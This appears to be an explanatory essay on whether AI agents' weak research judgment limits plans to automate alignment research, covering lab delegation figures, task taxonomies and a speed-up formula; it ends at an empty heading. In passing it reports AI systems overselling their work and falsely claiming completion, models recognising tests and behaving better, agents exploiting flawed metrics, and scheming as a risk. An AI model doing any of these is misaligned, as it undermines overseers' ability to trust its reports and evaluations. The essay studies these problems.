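# What weak research judgment in AI agents means for automating alignment research

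## What AI agents can and cannot yet do in alignment research

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to work out how to make other AI systems do what people intend. The leading AI companies expect to depend on it because their models increasingly help build the next models, and human safety researchers may not keep pace if that process speeds up. The research would be done by AI agents, which are language models that can operate a computer for hours, writing code, launching experiments, reading the results and trying again. Agents already do a good deal of this work, but there is much less evidence that they can decide which experiments are worth running. If they cannot, what happens to the plan to hand alignment research to AI?

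### The main terms

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. For example, a researcher might deliberately train a model to misbehave and then test whether a monitoring method detects it. Alignment concerns a system's motives, not its skill or morals. An aligned system could try to do what its user wants but be too weak to manage it, or, in an example from Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, it could run a phishing attack exactly as a scammer wished. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, for example by changing how a model is trained to raise its score on a coding test.

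Execution means carrying out research that someone has already specified: writing the code, running the experiment and analysing the output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests this on every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison with earlier models and with the person matters more than the figure of 52. Anthropic sets the goal and the measure in advance, so Claude never has to decide whether speed is the right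 goal.

Research judgment means deciding which problems, measures and experiments are worth pursuing, and what the results mean. Researchers also call it taste, which *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes as judging "which experiments are worth running before their outcomes are known". Suppose a team finds that its model flatters users, and has enough computing power for one study this month. It could build a better test for flattery, look inside the model for the cause, or decide that flattery is a distraction from some worse fault. An agent might carry out either study well, but choosing among these options takes judgment. So does choosing a research direction, the line of work a team settles on before designing any single experiment. The agents' director is whoever sets their problem, measure of success and budget, and in principle could also be an AI system.

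Alignment research depends on judgment partly because nobody can measure alignment directly. As Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, researchers cannot safely put an advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm to see whether it does. Researchers have to study an alignment proxy, something measurable that stands in for alignment, such as performance on an honesty test. Even if a system gets a perfect score, someone has to judge what its truthful answers to test questions imply about how it will behave once it has real power.

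### Where the plan came from

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team, argued in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that existing methods would not scale to such systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, so it works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Leike and Sutskever proposed building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then using vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence in stages. People still use the name for agents that propose, run and refine alignment experiments with little human help.

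To get the first automated researcher right, OpenAI's team planned to train models on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, using AI systems to help assess other AI systems. It also planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspect structures inside a model, and to train misaligned models deliberately to confirm that its techniques caught the worst faults. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then and gave it four years. In an interview later that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 and said the team would first train the automated researcher, then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence.

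The team collapsed before its deadline, but Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, still holds to a version of the plan. According to Transformer, he hopes the field can manage the "much easier" job of building a model that matches people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it. He also concedes that researchers have so far worked "on easy mode", since current models are not really superhuman. The plan appeals largely because there is a lack of alternatives. The companies fear that if AI systems start improving themselves, human-run safety work will fall hopelessly behind. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this as getting "left in the dust".

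Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out a step-by-step version of the plan in order to criticise it. Developers start with Agent 0, which is not scheming, meaning it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. Many copies of Agent 0 work alongside human researchers on techniques for aligning its successor, Agent 1. The research feeds into an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely it is that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the workforce studying Agent 2. Each later Agent N helps align Agent N+1 in the same way. The hope is that if each step up in capability is small, the current agent will be able to do the research it requires. People delegate more of the work each round, and hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at all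 the relevant alignment tasks.

Weak judgment becomes a problem for Leike and Sutskever's plan when agents have to choose what to study. Leike and Sutskever wrote of "human-level" as though it were a single threshold, but agents have since passed it for some kinds of research work and missed it for others. An agent that runs experiments as well as a good engineer but chooses them like a poor researcher can still use any amount of computing power. More copies of it would certainly produce more experiments, but it is less clear that they would produce better research directions.

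### How much the laboratories delegate now

Most of the figures on delegation come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can check few of them.

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced an R&D Automation Index, built from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3 AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, labelled "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent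 in February, and that more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above. No area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

On this scale, an AI system can count as leading a research project when a human writes the prompt, and only at level 5 would it identify the problem itself. The 26 per cent therefore mostly reflects how much of the execution Claude has taken over. It also covers AI research and development as a whole, with no separate rate for alignment work. The closest figure is for computing power. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part that AI drove. Agents may therefore have been doing proportionately more safety work than the company as a whole, but Raj notes Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time and relatively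 little computing power.

OpenAI had made a comparable announcement eleven days earlier. By its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents had run for less total time than the staff worked. OpenAI reports that its staff still choose the priorities, select the ideas and results worth pursuing, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Fortune (2026) reported that a few researchers seem comfortable managing many agents, while most use them more sparingly and hesitantly. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028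 and expects that such a system could also do alignment research.

Two of OpenAI's internal measurements bear on agents' judgment. In the first, the company sorted its agents' output by type of work, using an Epoch AI list that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That share could understate their influence on the agenda, since a decision may take a paragraph and the code that follows from it thousands of lines. The explicit statement that people set the priorities is probably stronger evidence. In the second, which covered six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. So agents often need steering on long tasks even after a person has chosen the task, and part of what the companies count as execution still involves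 human judgment.

The main outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. In 2026 METR assessed the risks from agents inside four frontier laboratories and, as Kanke reports, found no evidence that any laboratory left its research agenda or budget to agents. The laboratories might keep the agenda in human hands because agents choose badly, because the laboratories are cautious, or because nobody has tried the alternative. METR may also have missed a team that lets an agent pick its next project.

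METR researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and staff interviews, and published their results on 5 November. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. They attributed roughly 80 per cent of the gain to the use of AI in research and development, though they were very unsure of that share. Yet Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that these might soon matter more. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish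 likewise said that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers of this study have to rely on METR's judgment more than usual. The benchmarks behind the estimate cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. The study is also about building more capable models, so it bears on alignment research only indirectly. Still, if the estimate is anywhere near right, agents with weak judgment can help a company do capabilities research about twice as fast while people still choose the directions.

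### The gap, and four responses to it

Anthropic describes its own models in much the same way. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps persist when Claude has to choose goals. The company compares this to the stages of a career. A new employee gets a task, such as repairing an export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the approach alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter, which is the kind of decision Claude handles worst. In an April 2026 alignment project, Claude agents designed every experiment, but humans still chose the problem and created the scoring rubric.

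The execution–judgment gap is the difference between how well agents carry out research and how well they choose what research to do. The arguments that follow assume that this gap exists, which is contestable. The work that laboratories delegate to agents today does not establish what agents could do if allowed, and the few direct tests of models' judgment have had mixed results. Kanke found only limited evidence that agents' rankings improve the choice of experiments, while Anthropic's models have improved at picking the next step in a test that Anthropic designed. Anthropic also suggests that research taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. If so, the gap will eventually close, but developers who hand over alignment research before then will be relying on agents that choose poorly.

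There are roughly four ways to respond:

- People can keep choosing the directions and give agents the execution, much as the laboratories say they do now.
- People can let agents search freely for methods that work, and put the human effort into building measurements good enough to score what the agents find.
- Developers can treat the speed of automated research as a hazard in itself, because a mass of plausible but subtly mistaken results might convince them that a dangerous system is safe.
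- Developers can train agents to judge research as well as run it, and so try to close the gap.

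## Which steps of alignment research need judgment

All four responses depend on which steps of alignment research need judgment. If only a handful of decisions need it, a few experienced people could make those and leave the rest to agents. If nearly every step needs some, dividing the work that way is much harder. In the 2023 AXRP interview, Leike expected AI to take over one type of task after another, with people moving to the tasks that remained. Since then, Leike and two other researchers have each proposed a way of sorting the work, and their schemes give a rough idea of which tasks will stay with people longest.

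### Africa's four categories

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that five properties of a research task determine how quickly AI takes it over:

- how cheaply someone can check the output
- how clearly someone has specified the task
- how fast and direct the feedback is
- how much training data exists for that type of work
- how many fields the work combines

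Writing a function that has to pass a set of tests does well on all five properties, while deciding which AI danger a laboratory should study next does badly on all of them, since it draws on several fields and nobody may learn for years whether the answer was right. Africa finds that the properties tend to go together, so he groups research tasks into four categories, labeled A to D.

Category A is specified technical execution, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model, or training a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features) on a layer and with settings that a researcher has chosen. In March 2026 Africa expected AI to do nearly all of this work, for most tasks relevant to alignment, within six to twelve months. Six months have now passed, and OpenAI found that people stepped in on more than half of its agents' longer successful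 tasks, which suggests that six months was too short. Some of those tasks were probably more open-ended than category A, though, so his forecast could still hold.

Category B is open-ended technical work within one field. Examples are working out what one of the autoencoder's features represents, designing a new test for flattery, and proving a new property of a debate protocol, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. According to Africa, Google DeepMind's work on debate went slowly despite strong teams and AI help, partly because of problems that were hard to foresee. For example, the AI juries made errors that were too similar.

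Category C is formalization, or turning a vague worry into a precise question that someone can study. Africa's main example is defining "deceptive alignment" (roughly, a model pretending to share its developers' aims) precisely enough that a researcher could write a test for it and trust the test to measure the right thing. Another is working out what a developer would have to do to show that a model is not scheming. AI can suggest twenty possible definitions, but Africa thinks a person still has to judge which one captures the worry. He expects AI to make this work perhaps twice as productive, with no larger gain within 18 months. He also thinks difficulty with formalization holds back most of his team's research. The team explicitly says that three of its five research programmes still lack the right precise questions.

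Category D covers conceptual and strategic judgments about whether a research direction is worth pursuing, or how far to trust a model when the evidence about it is mixed. Africa suspects that AI will automate these judgments last, and bases advice about hiring and funding on that view.

Tasks can move between categories. If researchers found a quick way to test claims about alignment, such as a tool that turned a proposed definition into predictions, formalization would get the feedback it lacks and become more like category B. Africa also allows that taste may turn out to be ordinary reasoning over options that a machine could search, in which case the boundary he draws around category D might disappear suddenly.

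### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike's scheme, from a 2024 post, is simpler and depends almost entirely on how easily a task's results can be checked. As Bowkis and colleagues describe it, tasks fall on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, have unclear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

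Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write an exact rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people almost always get it right, so a developer can train a model on their answers. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise because people misjudge them in systematic ways. One of their examples is steering a whole body of research, which is close to Africa's strategic judgment.

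Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He does not know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labelled answers do not benefit from reasoning. He does not think automated alignment research has to wait for a solution, because researchers have found ways to score progress in several areas. For example, they can score how well a finished model behaves by having another AI system try to provoke it into misbehaving. Such scores make the daily work less fuzzy, but someone has to decide what they should measure.

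In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, now a researcher at Anthropic, divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. For the first, they check whether a number went up. For the second, which he calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or a result is interesting. For the third, conceptual research, they have to rely mainly on thinking about it. Much alignment research looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, so he is fairly optimistic about automating that part and then using it to help automate the rest.

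### Cotton-Barratt's three types of work

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) sorts alignment work by purpose. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, given some idea of what alignment is. Conceptual research aims to improve that idea, including how to measure alignment. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned. An AI system might do direct work by searching training data for material that could teach a model bad habits, or by supervising the model during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

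Although researchers usually design and run a test as part of the same project, Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual because he is asking what AI could automate separately. He accepts that the two are closely intertwined and that the design is often the hardest part. Once a benchmark exists, an agent can try many training methods and keep those that raise the score, but it has no comparable signal for whether the benchmark is a good one. For example, if an honesty test consists of factual questions, a model could improve its score just by learning more facts, and someone would have to notice that the test had been measuring knowledge. He concludes that AI could automate the rest of empirical research while people still had to design the measurements.

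Africa, Leike and Cotton-Barratt agree that AI can readily take over a fully specified experiment and has much more trouble deciding what to aim for, mainly because the result is hard to check. They disagree about the work in between. Africa puts designing a new test for flattery in category B, alongside other open-ended technical work, and reserves category C for work on hard-to-define concepts such as deceptive alignment. Cotton-Barratt would call both kinds of work conceptual. Africa's classification fits current practice better, since agents already generate test environments, but Cotton-Barratt's seems safer whenever people disagree about what a word like "flattery" covers.

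The schemes also classify experiment design differently. Cotton-Barratt calls it empirical, whereas Africa treats designing an experiment that would reveal something important about a threat as formalization. Africa's scheme has no separate category for direct work, which could fall into any of its four. The simplest direct work is filtering data. In the most advanced case Cotton-Barratt imagines, a model that is already fairly well aligned helps choose its own updates, which would require a great deal of judgment from the model.

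### One project, step by step

Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a model deceives people when it is under pressure. Researchers already use most of the methods this project would involve.

The team first has to choose which threat to study. It could have studied sabotage or flattery instead, and pressure might mean a sales target, an impatient user or the prospect of a shutdown. The choice depends on how likely and harmful each possibility is, and on what other teams are already studying. The team cannot tell from the experiment what it would have learned by studying something else.

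Next the team has to define deception. A false statement is not enough, because the model may be mistaken. The team could require that the model give the correct answer in a neutral conversation and then deny it under pressure, but that definition would miss a model that misleads people with true statements. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) points out that public benchmarks already cover deception, so the team could use an existing test instead. But that test would rely on another team's definition, which may not fit the threat this team has chosen.

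The third step is to build scenarios in which honesty puts the model at a disadvantage. For example, the model might run an online shop and have to tell its manager that it missed the month's target. Leike reports that at Anthropic, an auditing agent receives a scenario to investigate and tries to make the model under test misbehave, and a separate judge model evaluates the result. Scenarios also have to be convincing, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Leike found early signs of this in Anthropic's models, although he thinks it explains only a small part of their improvement.

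Running the scenarios is the most clearly defined step. The team chooses how many times to run each one, and an agent launches the jobs and collects the transcripts. Someone then has to read them. Most cases are probably clear, but some may be harder to judge, such as when the model reports that sales were "broadly in line with expectations" after missing the target by a tenth. The team can read a sample of transcripts and check how often its judgments match the judge model's.

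Finally, the team has to interpret the results. If the model deceived its manager in two scenarios out of a hundred, it might be honest, the scenarios might have been too mild, or the model might have recognised most of them as tests. The team also has to decide whether it can infer anything from the results about a more capable successor, whose alignment it cannot measure directly.

| Step | Main demand | How someone can check it | Do agents do it now? |
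|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the threat | Strategic judgment | Expert opinion, and perhaps later events | People choose; agents can suggest options |
| Define deception | Formalization | Argument and counterexamples | People choose; agents can propose definitions |
| Build scenarios | Open-ended technical work | Automatic checks that they run; people read them for realism | Largely, once people have set the target |
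| Run the scenarios | Specified execution | Automatically | Mostly |
| Read the transcripts | Fuzzy judgment that people can usually supervise | Comparison with a sample that people have read | Mostly, at Anthropic |
| Draw the conclusion | Strategic judgment | No direct test before the model is in use | People decide |

Reading transcripts is fuzzy work, yet Leike reports that Claude now does most of it at Anthropic, so the idea that agents do crisp work and people do fuzzy work does not fully hold. Claude may do most of this reading because transcripts are plentiful and each reading is short enough for a person to check.

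The steps also feed back into one another. A case like the answer about sales being "broadly in line" should make the team revisit its definition. If an agent reads the transcripts and labels that answer "honest", the people responsible for the definition may never see it.

### Small judgments inside execution

Even the steps that agents already do involve choices. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red-teaming, in which an AI system searches for ways to make another system misbehave. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the environment, how to interpret what the other model did and how to present the results, even though the task looks clear-cut because an attack either produces bad behaviour or fails. These choices affect larger judgments that people make, such as whether the experiment was valid and whether two experiments are independent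 evidence.

Agents can also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test might see the file name. The code would run and the results would look normal, so someone reviewing only the results would have no reason to suspect that the model had known about the test.

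In a comment under *Alignment is not solved*, one reader objected that every long "crisp" task contains dozens of these choices, including what to plot and which patterns to flag, so nobody could check them all. Leike replied that most of them arguably do not matter much, and he is probably right. But a reviewer who does not know which ones matter still has to look at a great many, and agents' own reports may not help. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt writes that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. In his experience, they do this mostly on larger or harder tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check.

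Human science has the same difficulty, which counts against Carlsmith's separation of normal science from conceptual research. A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* described looking up how long cells take to reabsorb various neurotransmitters and finding very different figures. In the commenter's example, some of the measurements rest on an incorrect assumption, of a kind researchers leave unstated because they do not realise they are making it. Finding such an error takes conceptual work, even though the question is empirical.

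### Measurements and estimates

The evidence is best for category A. Africa relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks agents can complete, on coding benchmarks and on the companies' own reports, which mostly agree. But benchmarks probably make agents look better than they are at research as a whole. *benchmarking real work*, a LessWrong post, explains that the tasks easiest to put in a benchmark are often those on which an agent can keep trying and see its score rise, and that these tasks are also convenient for training. The post adds, as anecdotal evidence, that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand.

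For category B, Africa cited FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, on which the best model scored 37.5 per cent in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Africa had tentatively expected AI to automate well-scoped theoretical work six to twelve months later than machine learning experiments, and the new score weakens the case for a long delay. The score is weaker evidence about alignment theory, because someone had already chosen these problems and their answers are easy to check.

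Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalization "Thin!" and knows of no good benchmark for it, so his estimates of a twofold gain and no major change for 18 months are informed guesses. His evidence on strategic judgment is mostly that people who expect AI to automate experiments have not said the same about setting the agenda. Anthropic has measured one part of strategic judgment with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety research proposals that experienced researchers have compared. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred answers 77 per cent of the time, even though its designers looked for cases on which people agree.

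The entries on what agents do now rest largely on Leike's account of his own company in January 2026, and partly on a sketch by Bowkis and colleagues of how early automation might look. Leike also reports that Claude models have passed his team's brainstorming interview since Sonnet 3.7, which suggests that agents can contribute ideas at the first two steps, but not that they can choose well among them. He adds that his team spends only a very small fraction of its time on decisions based on taste. That seems plausible, but a quick decision can affect much of the later work. The team studying deception might settle its definition in an afternoon and then spend weeks running scenarios that depend on it.

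## The case for humans directing and agents executing

If a decision that takes an afternoon can shape weeks of experiments, people could make the decision and leave the experiments to agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the simplest argument for this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 post about a team of Claude agents working on a single alignment problem. They write that the field has more promising directions than people to pursue them, so working on a well-specified problem takes researchers' time from "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". If agents take the well-specified problems, researchers can spend that time on the vaguer ones.

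Africa adds that setting good directions becomes more valuable as execution gets easier. Suppose one researcher runs four projects a year and one of them matters, while a colleague with better judgment gets two out of four. The better judgment produces one extra useful result a year. If agents let each of them run forty projects at the same success rates, it produces ten. These numbers are invented, and the comparison holds only if both people can properly supervise forty projects, which may be the hardest part.

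The argument also depends on people choosing what to work on better than agents do, and the evidence for that is mixed. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the best model tested matched experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of safety proposals 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. Wen and colleagues found that agents did better when each started from a different assigned direction, because undirected agents soon converged on a few ideas. But in an August 2026 Anthropic study, starting agents from human ideas did not improve their results. The last two studies both fixed the measure of success in advance, so neither tested whether agents could choose the problem themselves.

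### What the director does

Take the team studying whether a model deceives people under pressure, and suppose it gives the experiments to ten agents. The director's job is then roughly this:

1. Choose the problem.
2. Define success, including what would count as an improvement on scenarios the agents have never seen.
3. Set the budget, including how much computing power to keep back for checking the results.
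4. Assign directions. One agent might change the training data while another looks for signs of deception inside the model. In early trials by Wen and colleagues, loosely worded directions worked better than specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance.
5. Read the results, including the failures.
6. Stop or redirect agents whose line of work is going nowhere, or whose score is rising for the wrong reason.
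7. Decide what the team may conclude.

The most detailed record of how people and agents share these tasks comes from capabilities research. *Atria Dawn* (2026) covers 769 tasks from the development of a language model for research and engineering, described by 56 of the people involved. People made the final choice in 93.4 per cent of decisions about goals or scope, 81.9 per cent of those about what counted as acceptable work, and 85.5 per cent of those about methods. Agents proposed the option in only 16.9 per cent of decisions about goals, but in decisions about methods, the most common pattern was for an agent to propose and a person to select (55.4 per cent).

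The developers also asked what happened when a task ran into serious difficulty. In 76 per cent of 588 cases a person helped, usually by supplying missing context or working out what had gone wrong. People took over the work in less than 1 per cent of cases. So the directors mostly chose and explained, which fits the proposed division of labour. However, the figures rest on participants' recollections of their own project, and they don't measure whether the choices were good. A person who picks from options that an agent wrote also has less control than the 85.5 per cent suggests, because the agent may never have offered the best option.

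*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a similar division of work. The researcher set the task, supplied the field's conventions, authorised the large computing runs and was responsible for the final interpretation. The agent proposed control tests and rejected measures that proved unsuitable. It needed the researcher's approval to change any definition already fixed, so that nobody could adjust a definition after seeing the results. That rule would suit the deception project, where a small change in what counts as a lie could turn a bad result into a good one.

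### Lead researcher, benchmark designer, funder

People can direct agents closely or from a distance, and the case for human direction gets weaker as the distance grows.

The closest arrangement is a lead researcher with a team of agents. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), a case study on the spectra of stars, used an "Orchestrator" agent and eight specialists. The Orchestrator proposed milestones, assigned the work and collected the results. It took questions that needed a scientific decision to the human researchers and passed their answers on to the specialists. The researchers warn that giving agents different roles does not make their judgments independent. When three specialists agree, the director may be getting only one model's opinion.

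A benchmark designer directs agents less closely than a lead researcher does. The designer puts most of the effort into defining success, and agents then choose the methods, run the experiments and keep whatever raises the score. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. The designer makes fewer decisions, but each affects much more work, because if the measure has a flaw, every agent will exploit it.

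Human direction is most distant in the arrangement that Bowkis and colleagues expect at a later stage of automation. Agents would invent new research paradigms and measures, propose directions within them, and increasingly assemble the overall safety assessment. People would evaluate the finished work, steer it at a high level and decide who gets resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare this to a funding body judging what a research grant has produced. A funding body can ask for independent reviews from rival groups, but agents built on the same model would be poor substitutes for them. Agents would also make many of the judgments on which the safety conclusion depends.

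Wen and colleagues' argument about freeing researchers' time and Africa's about the value of direction best support humans acting as lead researchers. They give much less support to humans acting as funders, who still have authority over the research but may understand little of how it reached its conclusions. As agents produce more per instruction, a laboratory's staff could drift from the lead researcher's role to the funder's without deciding to.

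### The limit on speed

If people keep the judgment, the time it takes them limits how fast the whole project can go. Call the share of a project's time that goes on human judgment j, so that execution takes the remaining 1 − j. If agents make execution k times faster, it shrinks to (1 − j)/k, while judgment still takes j. The project then takes j + (1 − j)/k of its old time, so:

speed-up = 1 / (j + (1 − j)/k)

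Suppose a ten-day project involves three days of judgment and seven of execution, so j = 0.3. Agents that execute 20 times faster cut the seven days to about a third of a day, so the project takes 3.35 days and is about three times faster. Even if execution took no time, the three days of judgment would remain, so the speed-up could be at most about 3.3 times. These figures and those in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured j for alignment research.

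| Share of time on judgment (j) | Execution 5× faster | Execution 20× faster | Execution 100× faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once execution is 20 times faster, judgment takes up about 90 per cent of the time the ten-day project still needs. Halving the director's time would then save a day and a half, while doubling the agents' speed again would save less than a fifth of a day.

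*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much extra processors can speed up a computation, to human effort. Liang treats a task as a long series of decisions, some of which are new to the agent and need a person. In this model, better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but a task twice as long still takes twice the effort. Liang's simulations give the same result, but they are built on the same assumptions and so cannot confirm them. Liang acknowledges that the result follows almost directly from those assumptions, and that it would be most likely to fail if agents could learn during a task.

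The possible speed-up depends heavily on j, and estimates of j are poor. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good taste, because people could concentrate on "the single-digit fraction of work that is direction-setting". By the formula, a j of 5 per cent would allow a tenfold speed-up, while 30 per cent would allow only a threefold one. But Anthropic's fraction covers only direction-setting, and a director also has to read results and decide what they mean. The physics project could have provided a measurement of j, but the researchers did not record their active working time in a usable form. They recommend that future studies do so.

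The share of research tasks that only people can do need not stay fixed either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model in which every 1 per cent improvement in AI technology shrinks that share by a set percentage. In the model, the ceiling rises steadily but never disappears, because some human-only tasks always remain by assumption.

Projects also overlap, which the formula doesn't account for. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on the use of AI in hardware design, gives an example where speeding up a fifth of the work twentyfold makes the whole only 1.235 times faster, but it cautions that real workflows are not a single queue of tasks. A director can define the next problem while agents are still working on the last one, so ten projects run in parallel may together go faster than the formula predicts for each. A director can also use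 the gain to do more, for instance by testing for deception in a thousand scenarios instead of fifty. Liang mentions this possibility, but thinks it helps with routine problems and not with exploration.

A better reply is that directors decide faster and more wisely when agents can run experiments for them. Wen and colleagues list questions that researchers ask all the time, such as how far a direction would get with a given amount of computing power and which details decide whether a method works. Answering them used to take a lot of skilled labour, but researchers can now hand them to agents. Two people who might have argued for a week about which training method to pursue can try both overnight, so j falls and the next decision is better informed.

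This works best where an experiment can settle the argument. The deception team could apply two definitions of deception to the same transcripts and learn how often the results differ, but that wouldn't show which definition to use. Wen and colleagues also report that agents succeeded in many research directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers presumably learned something from that, but it also suggests that their judgment was less reliable than the case for human direction requires.

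### Whom to hire, and whether taste can be stored

If directors' time is the limit, a laboratory can try to get more of it. Africa therefore thinks research organisations should no longer hire or fund people mainly to carry out specified work. He would rather have people who can build tools around the agents, people unusually good at getting work out of Claude, and perhaps managers who have thought hard about how to coordinate groups. He wants his own team to concentrate on formalization and strategic judgment, and he wants outside funders and academia to support formalization and open-ended technical work.

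He also recommends hiring many people with good research taste and building infrastructure now so that they can get more done, though he has low confidence in the hiring advice. These people may be hard to find, because experienced researchers often disagree about which of two proposals is better. He expects funding the right mathematicians to become much more valuable if theory proves slow to automate, which now looks less likely. He warns that some of the open-ended work he wants funded could become automatable with little notice, for instance if models learned to explore visually how another model changes during training.

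Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, recorded one researcher's taste in a system called kkanbu, which agents could consult while studying how to steer a simulated four-legged robot around obstacles. An earlier version of the system had kept making small refinements to its best result. The researcher first taught kkanbu twelve convictions about research. Most of the rest of the profile came from interviews in which an AI model asked the questions and the researcher approved or edited the answers. The finished profile had 54 entries, most of them values, reasons and habits of inference, each with a confidence level. One is that a score the researcher cannot explain is not a real result. Agents consulted the profile at four points, including when they chose the next experiment and when they decided what to examine in the results.

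Zhang and colleagues then ran the same research loop with and without kkanbu, across eleven lines of research. The agents rejected roughly three quarters of their own hypotheses either way, and neither version went back to chasing the score. The researchers credit this to the rules both versions shared, such as a record of each prediction that nobody could alter after the experiment. The best controller from training came from the version without kkanbu, with a weighted success score of 91.0 against 88.5 with kkanbu. The version with kkanbu got the highest score, 92.4, by adding a collision filter to a controller it had already trained. But the researchers chose the filter's setting by comparing five settings on the test conditions, which probably inflates that score.

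The agents differed more in what they investigated. With kkanbu, they ran five experiments on adjusting a controller while it was in use, which the other agents never tried. Without kkanbu, agents in seven lines of research separately worked out that the robot's training demonstrations were the problem before one of them acted on it. Zhang and colleagues credit kkanbu with carrying such lessons between lines. But they had frozen its profile before the run, so the lessons probably came from what agents told it with each question, and a shared log of failures might have worked too.

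The experiment is weak evidence that a director's taste can be stored. A different researcher operated each version, so the researchers' skill may explain some of the differences, and the instructions shared by both versions already contained much of the taste. Kkanbu's hypotheses were right no more often than the other agents', and they included the failures that used the most resources. The stored profile seems to have broadened the search without making it more successful, on a problem that already had a clear score.

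### Reading what the agents did

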